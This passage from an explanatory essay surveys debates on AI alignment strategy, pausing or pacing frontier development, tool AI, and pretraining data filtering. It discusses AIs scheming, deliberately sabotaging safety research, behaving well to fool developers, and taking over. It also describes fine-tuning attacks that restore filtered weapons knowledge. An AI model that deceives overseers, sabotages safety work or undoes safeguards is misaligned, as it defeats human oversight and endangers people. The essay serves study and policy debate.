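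But they also disagree about how much partial success helps. Suppose Alder trains two versions of Alder-3, both at 80, above the danger level of 70. One is scheming. The other flatters people a little and cares too much about finishing its tasks, but it honestly tries to do good safety research and lets people correct it. Greenblatt would consider the second version much safer and would hope to use it to make a better successor. The author would expect both versions to see a reason to take power, because neither fully shares human values. On this view, partial alignment barely makes a more capable AI safer until the problem is very nearly solved.

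If that is right, Greenblatt's chain of successors, each a bit better aligned than the last, can't start. Otherwise, the handover could succeed even though the AIs doing the research were strong enough to rebel.

No one has yet built an AI that could test this, so both sides argue from comparisons. Yudkowsky points to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants and produced people who use contraception. In his reply to Yudkowsky's list, Christiano says animal breeding is a better comparison, since developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human ability, and he finds it plausible that the breeding would stop working far beyond that range. This is only an analogy, but it describes the kind of case Greenblatt needs to be possible, in which imperfect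 methods work for an AI at the level of human experts and fail for a superintelligence.

Whether AI can help before it becomes dangerous also depends on how clever the research has to be. Another commenter on the essay compared alignment to digging without knowing what lies below. If it is all sand, a lot of ordinary labour will get through it. If there is bedrock under the sand, AIs could solve many small problems but make no progress on the deep ones. The commenter thought bedrock more likely, which would raise the ability an AI needs to be useful and leave a smaller gap, or none, between useful and dangerous.

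### The ordering error

Another objection, made by Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues in *The Compendium* (2024), is that using AIs to solve alignment involves an "ordering error", because people need to have solved alignment before they can use AIs safely and effectively. They complain that "alignment gets implicitly solved" at some point, without anyone offering a plan for solving it.

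Suppose AIs produce decades' worth of alignment research in a few months, and people can't tell whether it is right. They would have to take the AIs' word for it, but they wanted the research because they didn't know how to build AIs they could trust.

The objection casts more doubt on whether AI below the danger level would help than on whether it would be safe. Countermeasures can keep people safe from a takeover by such an AI even if it has bad goals, but they don't guarantee that it will do good work. Carlsmith worries about "differential sabotage", in which power-seeking AIs deliberately do worse on safety research than on other work, such as making AI more capable. To catch this, people have to be able to recognise bad safety research.

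Carlsmith's answer is to start with research that people can check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he counts both experiments and formal methods, such as mathematical proofs, as ways of checking. Christiano is also optimistic about checking. He says that in almost every field it is much easier to recognise a good solution than to come up with one.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think alignment is different. They explain why in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a real solution to require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years. An AI that could supply that understanding would, they think, be smart enough to be deceptive. They also say the field hasn't shown it can tell good plans from bad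 ones, even when all the plans come from humans who aren't trying to fool anyone. Noticing a flaw may not help much either, because developers can keep sending the AI back until its plan is too complicated for them to find anything wrong with it.

Christiano partly agrees. He thinks that people often settle arguments about methods slowly, by seeing what fails, and that companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment. Ordinary commercial failures may therefore not reveal which alignment ideas are wrong until it is too late.

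A plan that relies on AI for safety work could fail even if the AI isn't deceptive. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AIs that aren't trying to sabotage anything could still produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment, which might lead people to deploy a misaligned AI. They blame the fuzzy tasks that Leike also finds hard, such as deciding which lines of research are worth pursuing and whether the whole body of work is broad enough.

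The problem also gets harder from one generation to the next. According to Bowkis and colleagues, if the next AI will also do alignment research, assessing its safety includes estimating how well anyone will be able to judge that research. Without that estimate, nobody can rely on the assessment of the AI after it. Alder would have to ask whether Alder-3 is safe and also whether it could trust Alder-3's later findings about Alder-4.

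In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that members of the AI Futures Project published in 2025, an AI called Agent-3 more or less tries to align its successor but fails for much the same reasons as the human staff. It can't tell success from failure well enough, and the people in charge won't give up enough performance for safety. An AI helper could therefore be well below the danger level and still lead people to build something above it.

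AIs can already do some alignment work whose results can be scored. Anthropic found in 2026 that AI agents could devise ways to reduce failures such as deception, and the best of these outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. The ordering error is a more serious problem for alignment work that nobody knows how to score.

### The first critical try

Even good research on weaker AIs might not apply to stronger ones. MIRI calls plans to align superintelligence with the help of unaligned AIs "unsound", partly because many problems don't show up while an AI is too weak to be dangerous. It compares testing such an AI to judging whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

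Yudkowsky gave a rough version of this argument in 2022. At some level of ability, an AI might start behaving well to fool its developers. If this problem arises about midway through the problems of superintelligence, about half of them will first appear after AIs have begun to hide what they are like. Developers could try to produce the later problems in the laboratory beforehand, but they would have to predict what those problems are, and their solutions would have to keep working in much more capable AIs.

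This is why Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler calls the situation "one-strike-and-you're-out", but stresses that the book doesn't present alignment as impossible. Some pioneers of flight died jumping off hilltops, but others could learn from what went wrong, whereas an error with a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

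Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that they can't learn anything beforehand. Researchers can study deception in weaker models, for example. He says that if they never solve it, they lose anyway, and if they do, they can go on to study the problems it was hiding. He also sees no reason why developers would align an AI at a low level of intelligence and then rely on that at a much higher one, since they can keep training it as its intelligence gradually increases.

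The philosopher William MacAskill and the editor Clara Collier objected in reviews that the book relies on a sudden jump in capability. A first critical try doesn't require a jump, because even smooth progress eventually crosses the danger level. But without a jump, the last AI below that level would be very similar to the first one above it, so tests on the earlier AI would be much more informative. The tests could still mislead if the later AI behaved differently because it had a real chance of taking over.

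*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, another response to the book, proposes a plan much like Greenblatt's. To support it, the response cites research in which models that had learned to follow instructions on a narrow task, such as answering questions in English, also followed instructions in programming and in other languages. Likewise, AIs might keep following instructions when people give them much more freedom than they had in training. The experiments do show that the habit carries over to other kinds of task. But none of those models could have gained power by disobeying, so the experiments don't show what an AI would do if it could, which is MIRI's worry.

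MIRI's leaders would rather make human researchers smarter than rely on AI ones. According to Carlsmith, they thought as of early 2024 that humanity should enhance human intelligence before trying to solve alignment. Greenblatt suggested in the October 2025 exchange that weaker AIs could help with this or help to buy time. His opponent didn't think this justified letting the companies continue, but was open to narrow AIs built for human enhancement if a treaty could define them without leaving huge loopholes.

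## Proposals to stop at a chosen level and stay there

Even people who expect a period when AI is strong enough to help but too weak to be dangerous doubt that it will last long enough by itself. In the AI Futures Project's default forecast, only two months separate AI at the level of top experts from superintelligence. AIs could produce a lot of research in that time, but people could check very little of it. Several groups therefore want companies or governments to deliberately hold AI development back. They disagree about how capable AI should be at that point and whether anyone could keep it there until the research is done.

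### Plan A: stopping at top-expert AI

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, which the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as they normally would and try to thwart it when that suits them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author and former OpenAI researcher, told Alexander to think of the plan as a floor, meaning that anyone with a different AI policy should ask whether it leads somewhere at least as good.

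Under the plan, the United States and China, and through them the rest of the world, first stop training new models. Each country declares its data centres, and inspectors check that the chips there run only existing models. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview with Kokotajlo, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The first equipment for these checks would cost a few billion dollars.

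After long negotiations, training resumes under a rule called "total research transparency". Frontier companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but keep the weights private. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief would need them to run it. If one government dislikes something it sees, it can ask the other to agree to a ban. AI becomes more capable under these rules until about 2035, when it reaches the top-expert level. Development then stops for roughly five years while people and AIs work on making superintelligence safe, and resumes once they are confident they can do so.

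Even with this slowdown, change would feel fast to anyone living through it. The scenario has GDP growth of about 85% by 2032 or 2033, and by the middle of the decade the population of AI workers doubles once or twice a year.

These proposals let AI get this far mainly so that it can help. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explains that slowing down matters most late in takeoff, when going too fast is most dangerous and extra time is more useful because smarter AIs can use it to work on alignment and governance. On Greenblatt's figures, six months with well-aligned top-expert AI would give one company the equivalent of 10,000 experts working for 25 years. Six months at Alder-1's level would give Alder only six months of work by its human staff.

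They also doubt that any deal would last. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, fell apart after about thirty years. If an AI treaty did the same, the race would begin again, and they would rather people built superintelligence sooner under good conditions than later in a chaotic race. A long halt also gives secret projects time to catch up, which they can't do on smuggled chips while the open projects keep growing.

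It is doubtful that this stopping place lies inside the window. Greenblatt's opponent in the October 2025 exchange gave top-expert AIs about a 60% chance of being able to take over, and Plan A would have huge numbers of them working throughout the economy. Plan A relies on countermeasures to reduce this risk. Open research lets outsiders look for flaws in every new design, and the two governments keep the means to destroy the data centres. Plan A's greatest concern is a harmful AI design that gets past all the safeguards. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow Plan A, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but he still thinks every alternative is worse. Plan A gives a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen.

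Restarting after a stop is a problem in itself. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, compares it to ordinary regulation in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Within one country, a regulator can inspect a company's secrets, judge whether its next model is safe and keep those secrets from competitors. An international regulator would have both American and Chinese staff, and each government would assume that anything it showed them would reach the other. Plan A avoids this problem by making the algorithms public. Carlsmith expects national security officials to find that very hard to accept, especially in the leading country, which would give up its algorithmic lead. Secret projects could also use the published research.

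### Plan S: stopping now

MIRI would stop much sooner. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, which the AI Futures Project calls "Plan S". Like Plan A, it depends on the United States and China leading a coalition, but it doesn't let AI reach the top-expert level first. The treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and allows runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring. The leading models of 2023 already took well over 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could legally train a new frontier model, though people could keep using existing ones.

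A limit on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve, because the same number of operations then produces a more capable AI. The treaty therefore bans research that would make such improvements. It also requires owners of all but the smallest clusters of AI chips to keep the chips where inspectors can monitor them. MIRI's researchers admit that people would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. They also admit that a government could abuse the powers the treaty creates, though they think the risk of authoritarianism is greater on the present course.

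Plan A argues that people should prefer Plan S if they think the deal would be stable and that building more capable AIs early on would either add little to safety or add more danger than help. They should prefer Plan A if they think the deal would be unstable and that more capable AIs would be both helpful and safe. The paper leans towards Plan A on the grounds that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade and start another race. But one author wrote in the comments on the announcement that Plan S is a serious proposal and "might even be better".

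Plan A also needs a deal that lasts about a decade. It has to start before 2030, when superintelligence would otherwise arrive, and hold until 2040. If both plans' deals broke down after eight years, Plan A would have provided years of research help from increasingly capable AIs, but top-expert AI would already exist and superintelligence might be only weeks or months away. Plan S would have provided much less help but left racing countries further from superintelligence.

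How long a stop has to last also depends on what people use it for. MIRI's leaders want to make human researchers smarter, and Carlsmith thinks any way of doing this with biological brains would take more than a decade. Researchers would have to develop the methods, produce the enhanced people and wait for them to work at the speed of a human brain. He thinks AIs could do alignment research much sooner. Someone who doesn't trust AIs with alignment research therefore needs a treaty that lasts longer than someone who does.

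### Amodei's alternative: slowing down

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. But he wants companies to slow down.

People proposed a pause as early as 2023, and Amodei still thinks it made little sense. In his September essay he questions what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception, manipulation or hacking. He says studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

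Carlsmith wants to stop in the window because AIs there can do the research. Amodei argues in this passage that AIs have become worth studying. A model can be worth studying well before it can do good research, so Amodei's reason for slowing down applies at a lower level of capability.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing far faster since roughly the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the swarm of OpenAI agents. He worries that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

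He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though they may need the government's help to do this legally. He wants democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

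In his November essay, Amodei also suggests a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. He fears "full" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor and that one builds the next, without any human involvement or understanding. He compares the proposal to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

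The company also delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment first, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than 6–12 months.

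### How much time these measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has a mathematical model of takeoff that can estimate how long a policy would delay later milestones. Lifland used it to assess Amodei's proposals. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the model separately to estimate the delay to superintelligence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of limiting what share of its computing power a company can spend on making AI more capable.

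| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months to fully automated AI research and 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland); 126 days to superintelligence with a 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) |
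| 15% cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year to the period of very rapid AI self-improvement (Larsen and Dean) |

The six-week delay does so little because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. When the training run starts in January, the company can use whatever it has learned since November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

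A waiting period, by contrast, affects every new model. Gould and Bostock explain that its effect is still modest because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. Alder's models used to improve by 20 points every nine months. At that rate, a 60-day wait would leave its researchers using a model about 4 points behind the newest one. If progress were ten times faster, the same wait would put them 44 points behind. The rule therefore has the most effect when takeoff is fast, which is when people most need it. The AI Futures Project points out that people who don't expect a fast takeoff have less reason to object, since they should expect the rule to slow research only slightly.

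In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project says that capping computing power at a constant percentage adds time mostly while AIs are still fairly weak. A rule that companies can use only models at least nine months old for AI research would allow faster progress early on and slower progress later. For someone who wants a longer window, the timing of the delay matters as much as its total length. A year added before AI reaches the useful level gives people more time to prepare, but no more time with AIs that can do the work.

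Enforcing Larsen and Dean's cap would require checking how companies use their chips. Each company would log every job, sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor verified them. Work that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capability research. In one illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%.

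The AI Futures Project earlier suggested another way to stop companies from disguising capability research as safety work. Companies would have to use perhaps a quarter of their computing power for safety research and publish the code and results. A company that used this share to improve its models' abilities would pay the full cost and give the benefits to its competitors.

All the estimates for waiting periods come from the same model, so Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm Lifland's. Lifland also stresses that the estimates are highly uncertain. He generously assumed that the 60–90-day rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's rule covers only significantly more capable models.

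Even so, the estimates are a problem for Amodei, who hopes to gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would gain less time than that, whether or not a year or two would be enough. An agency could get closer to his goal by lengthening the waiting period.

Lifland doesn't think a year or two would be enough. Larsen and Dean say that the year gained from their cap is most likely too little to prevent a takeover, and that people should use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that good practices can make the risk very small. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But nobody knows how quickly extra research would reduce the risk from much more capable ones, and the disagreement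 over whether a year or two is enough depends mostly on that.

China limits how long the United States can slow down alone. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about 4–8 months, but estimates that China would need around a year to catch up if American development halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. To show how a risk limit might work, it supposes that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that careful regulation could reduce this to about 40% while the United States kept its lead. These figures are only examples, but even 40% would be a terrible risk to accept.

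Getting it much lower would probably take an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

Carlsmith thinks people are often too pessimistic about such agreements because they treat the situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his two-country example, the chance of extinction is 50% if the first country builds superintelligence, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the first country expects its rival to race, it has a reason to race too. But if it expects its rival to hold back, racing would add 40 percentage points of risk, and it could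 easily decide that winning wasn't worth it. Both racing and restraint can therefore be stable, depending on what each side expects of the other. The argument for restraint only works if both governments believe the danger is real.

### When to slow down

If people can restrain AI for only a few years in total, it matters which years they choose. Carlsmith's 2025 essay suggests using them in the window, where AI can do much of the safety work. His 2026 essay explains why he expects restraint to last years, not decades. From 2012 to about 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half.

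A pause would probably slow this progress, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AIs that could do the research might speed it up. Governments can find large data centres much more easily than they can find people working on algorithms. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years and perhaps longer. He thinks these would be the most valuable years for alignment research anyway.

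Waiting also does harm, because people die in the meantime from things that a safe superintelligence might prevent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that the best delay for people alive today is at most a few years, starting when developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. He argues that this holds even if the initial danger is very high, because the best length depends on how quickly a delay reduces the danger. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations. He assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the yearly chance of some other catastrophe destroying humanity's future is 0.1%. On these figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks alignment research could easily achieve that each year for several years, though maybe not for decades.

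These arguments for stopping late assume that people will manage to stop when they mean to. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises plans under which a company keeps developing models until it can no longer convince outside auditors that the next one is safe. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may turn out to be weaker than expected. Alder might plan to stop just below its danger level of 70, but if the last model before the stop came out at 80 instead of 68, Alder would already have a dangerous model.

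Westover gives other reasons for starting early. A company with poor security that gets close to building a dangerous model may have the model or the recipe stolen, even if it never uses the model itself. Rivals also have little reason to believe a promise to stop once things become dangerous, whereas a company that accepts the losses from slowing down now shows that it is serious. And if the time to stop arrives without warning, governments may have to negotiate a treaty in a hurry. He accepts that continuing until AIs can help protect the companies' systems, and pausing there, might be better for security. But he objects that a rule based only on the danger of each new model leaves no room to weigh this.

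Stopping may also get harder as AI improves. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (MichaelDickens, 2026) argues that AI able to do most jobs would be so valuable that companies would fight hard against a pause. An AI good enough to speed up safety research could also speed up capability research, probably by more, because capability progress is easier to measure. One person in a garage might then be able to do research that used to take a team of experts, and inspectors would struggle to find that person. Dickens's main counterpoint is that the public already dislikes AI and might support a pause much more if AI started taking people's jobs.

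Practicing restraint early may increase the capacity for it, so starting early doesn't have to use it all up. Carlsmith raises this possibility himself, and Lifland likes Anthropic's 14-day wait partly because it provides practice. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether pacing should already be aggressive. But they all want moderate pacing now, and they are confident that aggressive pacing should begin around the time AI can fully automate software engineering. They warn that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached that point, it may already have passed more dangerous ones.

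A long slowdown can also make a later takeoff faster. Plan A lets countries keep building data centres, partly so that the open projects stay ahead of secret ones. If the world's computing power doubled every year during the five-year stop, there would be 32 times as much at the end. If the deal then broke down, governments could use all of it for capability research done by top-expert AIs. Tom Davidson, whose takeoff forecast Alexander discussed, calls this Plan A's "dry tinder" problem.

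The scenario's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, putting each country's chips within easy reach of its rival's forces. If the deal ends, America and Canada move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys them to prevent their capture. The same happens in Mongolia with the roles reversed. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, accepts that building so many data centres is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious threat and both the inspections and the plans for destruction are reliable. The plans for destruction are the hardest to trust, since nobody could fully test them before a crisis between two nuclear powers.

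One commenter on the announcement would restrict the supply of chips instead and let algorithms improve, and thought this alone might gain 15–30 years in many scenarios. Fewer chips would be available for a sudden race, but better algorithms would keep increasing what developers could do with them. MIRI's treaty, which restricts both chips and algorithms, would leave developers the least to draw on in a sudden race, but the people relying on it would have to do most of the safety work themselves.

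## Limiting which abilities an AI has

A treaty or a pause holds AI at some overall level of capability. Developers could instead let some abilities grow while limiting others, so that an AI becomes very good at the work people need without gaining everything it would need to take over. They wouldn't have to keep its overall capability within a narrow range, but they would have to get the mix of abilities right.

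### What a single score hides

An AI's abilities don't all improve at the same rate. In January 2025, *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* estimated that frontier systems' knowledge ranged from middle-school to graduate level, depending on the subject and on how closely a task resembled their training. The top of that range has risen a lot since then. MIRI expects weak AIs to be uneven in this way, but expects strong ones to fall well outside the human range.

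Suppose Alder scores its models separately on mathematical proof and long-term planning, then averages the two scores. One model gets 95 for proof and 25 for planning, and another gets 45 for proof and 75 for planning, so both average 60. Suppose also that proving a piece of security software has no flaws requires a proof score of 80, and that taking over requires a planning score of at least 70. The first model can do the proof but can't take over. Alder couldn't use the average to distinguish it from the second model, which can't do the proof and might be able to take over.

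A safety job needs a set of abilities, *S*, each above some minimum, and a takeover needs another set, *T*. If *T* includes an ability that *S* doesn't, developers can limit that ability and let the others grow. But there are probably many ways to take over, each with its own *T*, and developers would have to block all of them. An AI might also make up for a missing ability by using a tool, another AI or a person.

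Carlsmith introduced his single scale in an earlier essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). The commenter John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, accepted the scale as a toy model and objected more to the "safety range", meaning the highest capability that a developer can safely deploy. This could mean what a company could deploy if it did everything right, which Wentworth thinks no company of more than about ten people has ever done in a new field. It could also mean what the company could deploy given how well its staff actually work together, which might be far less. He also doubted that it makes sense to separate the safety range from the capability frontier, since most of what people do affects both.

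Carlsmith replied that his earlier essay had listed many of these complications, including that capability and safety both have many dimensions. He had tried more complicated versions and decided against them. He still finds it natural to think of risk as rising with capability, and of safety as having to keep up. So neither of them thinks the single scale describes real AIs accurately, but they disagree about whether it is a good enough simplification. It isn't good enough for someone who wants to adjust an AI's mix of abilities, because a single scale can't show how strong the AI is at each one.

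Carlsmith's definition of the sweet spot leaves room for this approach. In a footnote, he notes that AIs might have no way to disempower humanity because they aren't agents. But he also worries about "uneven capability arrival", in which AI learns to automate capability research long before it learns to do useful safety work. If nobody chooses which abilities AI develops, it could easily develop the wrong mix.

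### Services, scientists and tools

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed replacing a single general AI with many narrow services. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services. Each would do a limited task with limited time and resources, and no single agent would pursue long-term goals across all the tasks. Drexler thinks the services could together do whatever people would want from a general AI, including AI research, because they could improve one another without any one system rebuilding itself. For safety work, one service could suggest a design and another could look for flaws in it, while people decided what to build.

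Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, wants to build AI without goals or the power to act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One comes up with theories that would explain the data, and the other uses these theories to answer questions. Both use probabilities to express uncertainty. Bengio and his colleagues think this system would still be very useful, because much of science consists of explaining and predicting. It could also act as a guardrail for other AIs by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm. The action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough.

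Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, gives developers more choice about what to leave out. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. "Tool AI" lacks at least one of these. A program that predicts protein shapes can do so better than any person, but it does nothing else. A driverless car acts on its own, but only on the road. Aguirre thinks people could get most of the benefits they want from systems like these, and he would use legal liability and limits on computing power to stop companies from combining all three properties.

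All three proposals assume that a takeover requires an AI to pursue a goal for a long time across many kinds of task, and that most useful work doesn't. The second assumption is plausible for work like checking software or predicting the effects of a drug. It is less plausible for research, because a research project is a long series of decisions about what to try next, and people must make those decisions if the AI doesn't.

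### Why people turn tools into agents

The usual objection to tool AI is that agents are better, as Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool that recommends a trade has to wait for a person to approve it, but an agent can make the trade immediately. A company that requires human approval will therefore be slower than rivals that don't. Agents can also learn more because they can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more time on.

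Turning a tool into an agent may take very little work. Someone can ask a model for the next step towards a goal, have a simple program carry it out, give the model the result and ask again. The model only answers one question at a time, but the whole system pursues the goal. Companies already sell agents that work roughly like this. A Scientist AI with no goals of its own could be used in the same kind of loop if someone kept asking it which action was most likely to make them rich.

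Drexler argues that a general agent would offer little that a collection of services couldn't, but so far customers seem to think agents offer more. Bengio's guardrail is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on other people giving up agents. Aguirre proposes changing the law so that companies can't profit from building the most dangerous combination of abilities.

A single developer could also decide to use its best model only as a tool. For instance, Alder could have its researchers approve every experiment. But a rival that let its model run experiments by itself might soon have the better model. Alder would still need an agreement with its competitors, although companies might be more willing to limit their models' autonomy than to stop improving them.

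### Filtering out knowledge before training

Developers can also try to keep particular knowledge out of a model. Most research on this is about preventing misuse, especially people using AI to help them build weapons. But an AI trying to take over might also try to make a pathogen, so the same methods could block one way of doing so.

Removing knowledge from a trained model is hard. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous questions or to act as if it had forgotten the answers, but a little *fine-tuning* (further training on a small set of examples) often brings the knowledge back. Researchers have therefore tried removing dangerous text from the training data before pretraining.

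O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion *parameters*, or weights. They wanted the models to know little about dual-use biology, which helps with both medicine and weapons. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. In the strong version of the filter, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a weaker version, during the last stage of training, a second AI checked the flagged documents and put back the ones that seemed harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

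They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They threw out many questions that models could guess. On the full test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%. In a harder version, where the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

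The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 300 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted this attack after 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps had been enough to undo earlier safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to do that could probably carry on longer. The researchers think getting the right text may be harder. Making the harmless dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000, and a dangerous one would take rarer expertise.

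Filtering failed when the researchers gave the models a passage that contained the answer, because the filtered models could understand it and answer well. A second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous material, prevented this, but none of the safeguards the researchers tried could withstand fine-tuning combined with helpful passages. An AI with internet access could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is that easy to find, a person could look it up without AI. Their point is somewhat reassuring about misuse, but not about an AI acting on its own.

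Anthropic ran a similar experiment with a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would have given 25%, so filtering cut the model's accuracy above chance by about a third. The model's other abilities didn't fall significantly.

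The experiment also showed how hard it can be to choose a filter. In a preliminary test, prompting a large model was the best method for recognising harmful documents. But when the researchers added this method as a second check on real training data, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the AI-written documents in the preliminary test were too unlike the real data.

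Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, and tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An article about growing vegetables might lose a phrase about food poisoning but keep the rest. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The model trained without the medical words and phrases scored close to chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology and just as well in other subjects.

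Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models got bigger. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful shown to it later. They argue that even then, the model would have to reason through the problem at length in writing, which would give monitoring systems more chances to detect the attempt.

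The amount of training needed to undo filtering varies enormously between experiments. In *DETER* (2026), which also used medicine as a stand-in, the largest filtered model had about a billion parameters. Training that model on only 100,000 tokens of medical text made its predictions as good as an unfiltered model's. Combining filtering with training the model to do badly on medical text raised this to about 2 million tokens. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested whether models could answer questions, while *DETER* measured how well they predicted text. But they are a reason not to assume that a filtered model will stay ignorant.

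Some developers already filter training data. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for a model whose weights it released publicly. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers have improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes.

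### Putting knowledge where developers can remove it

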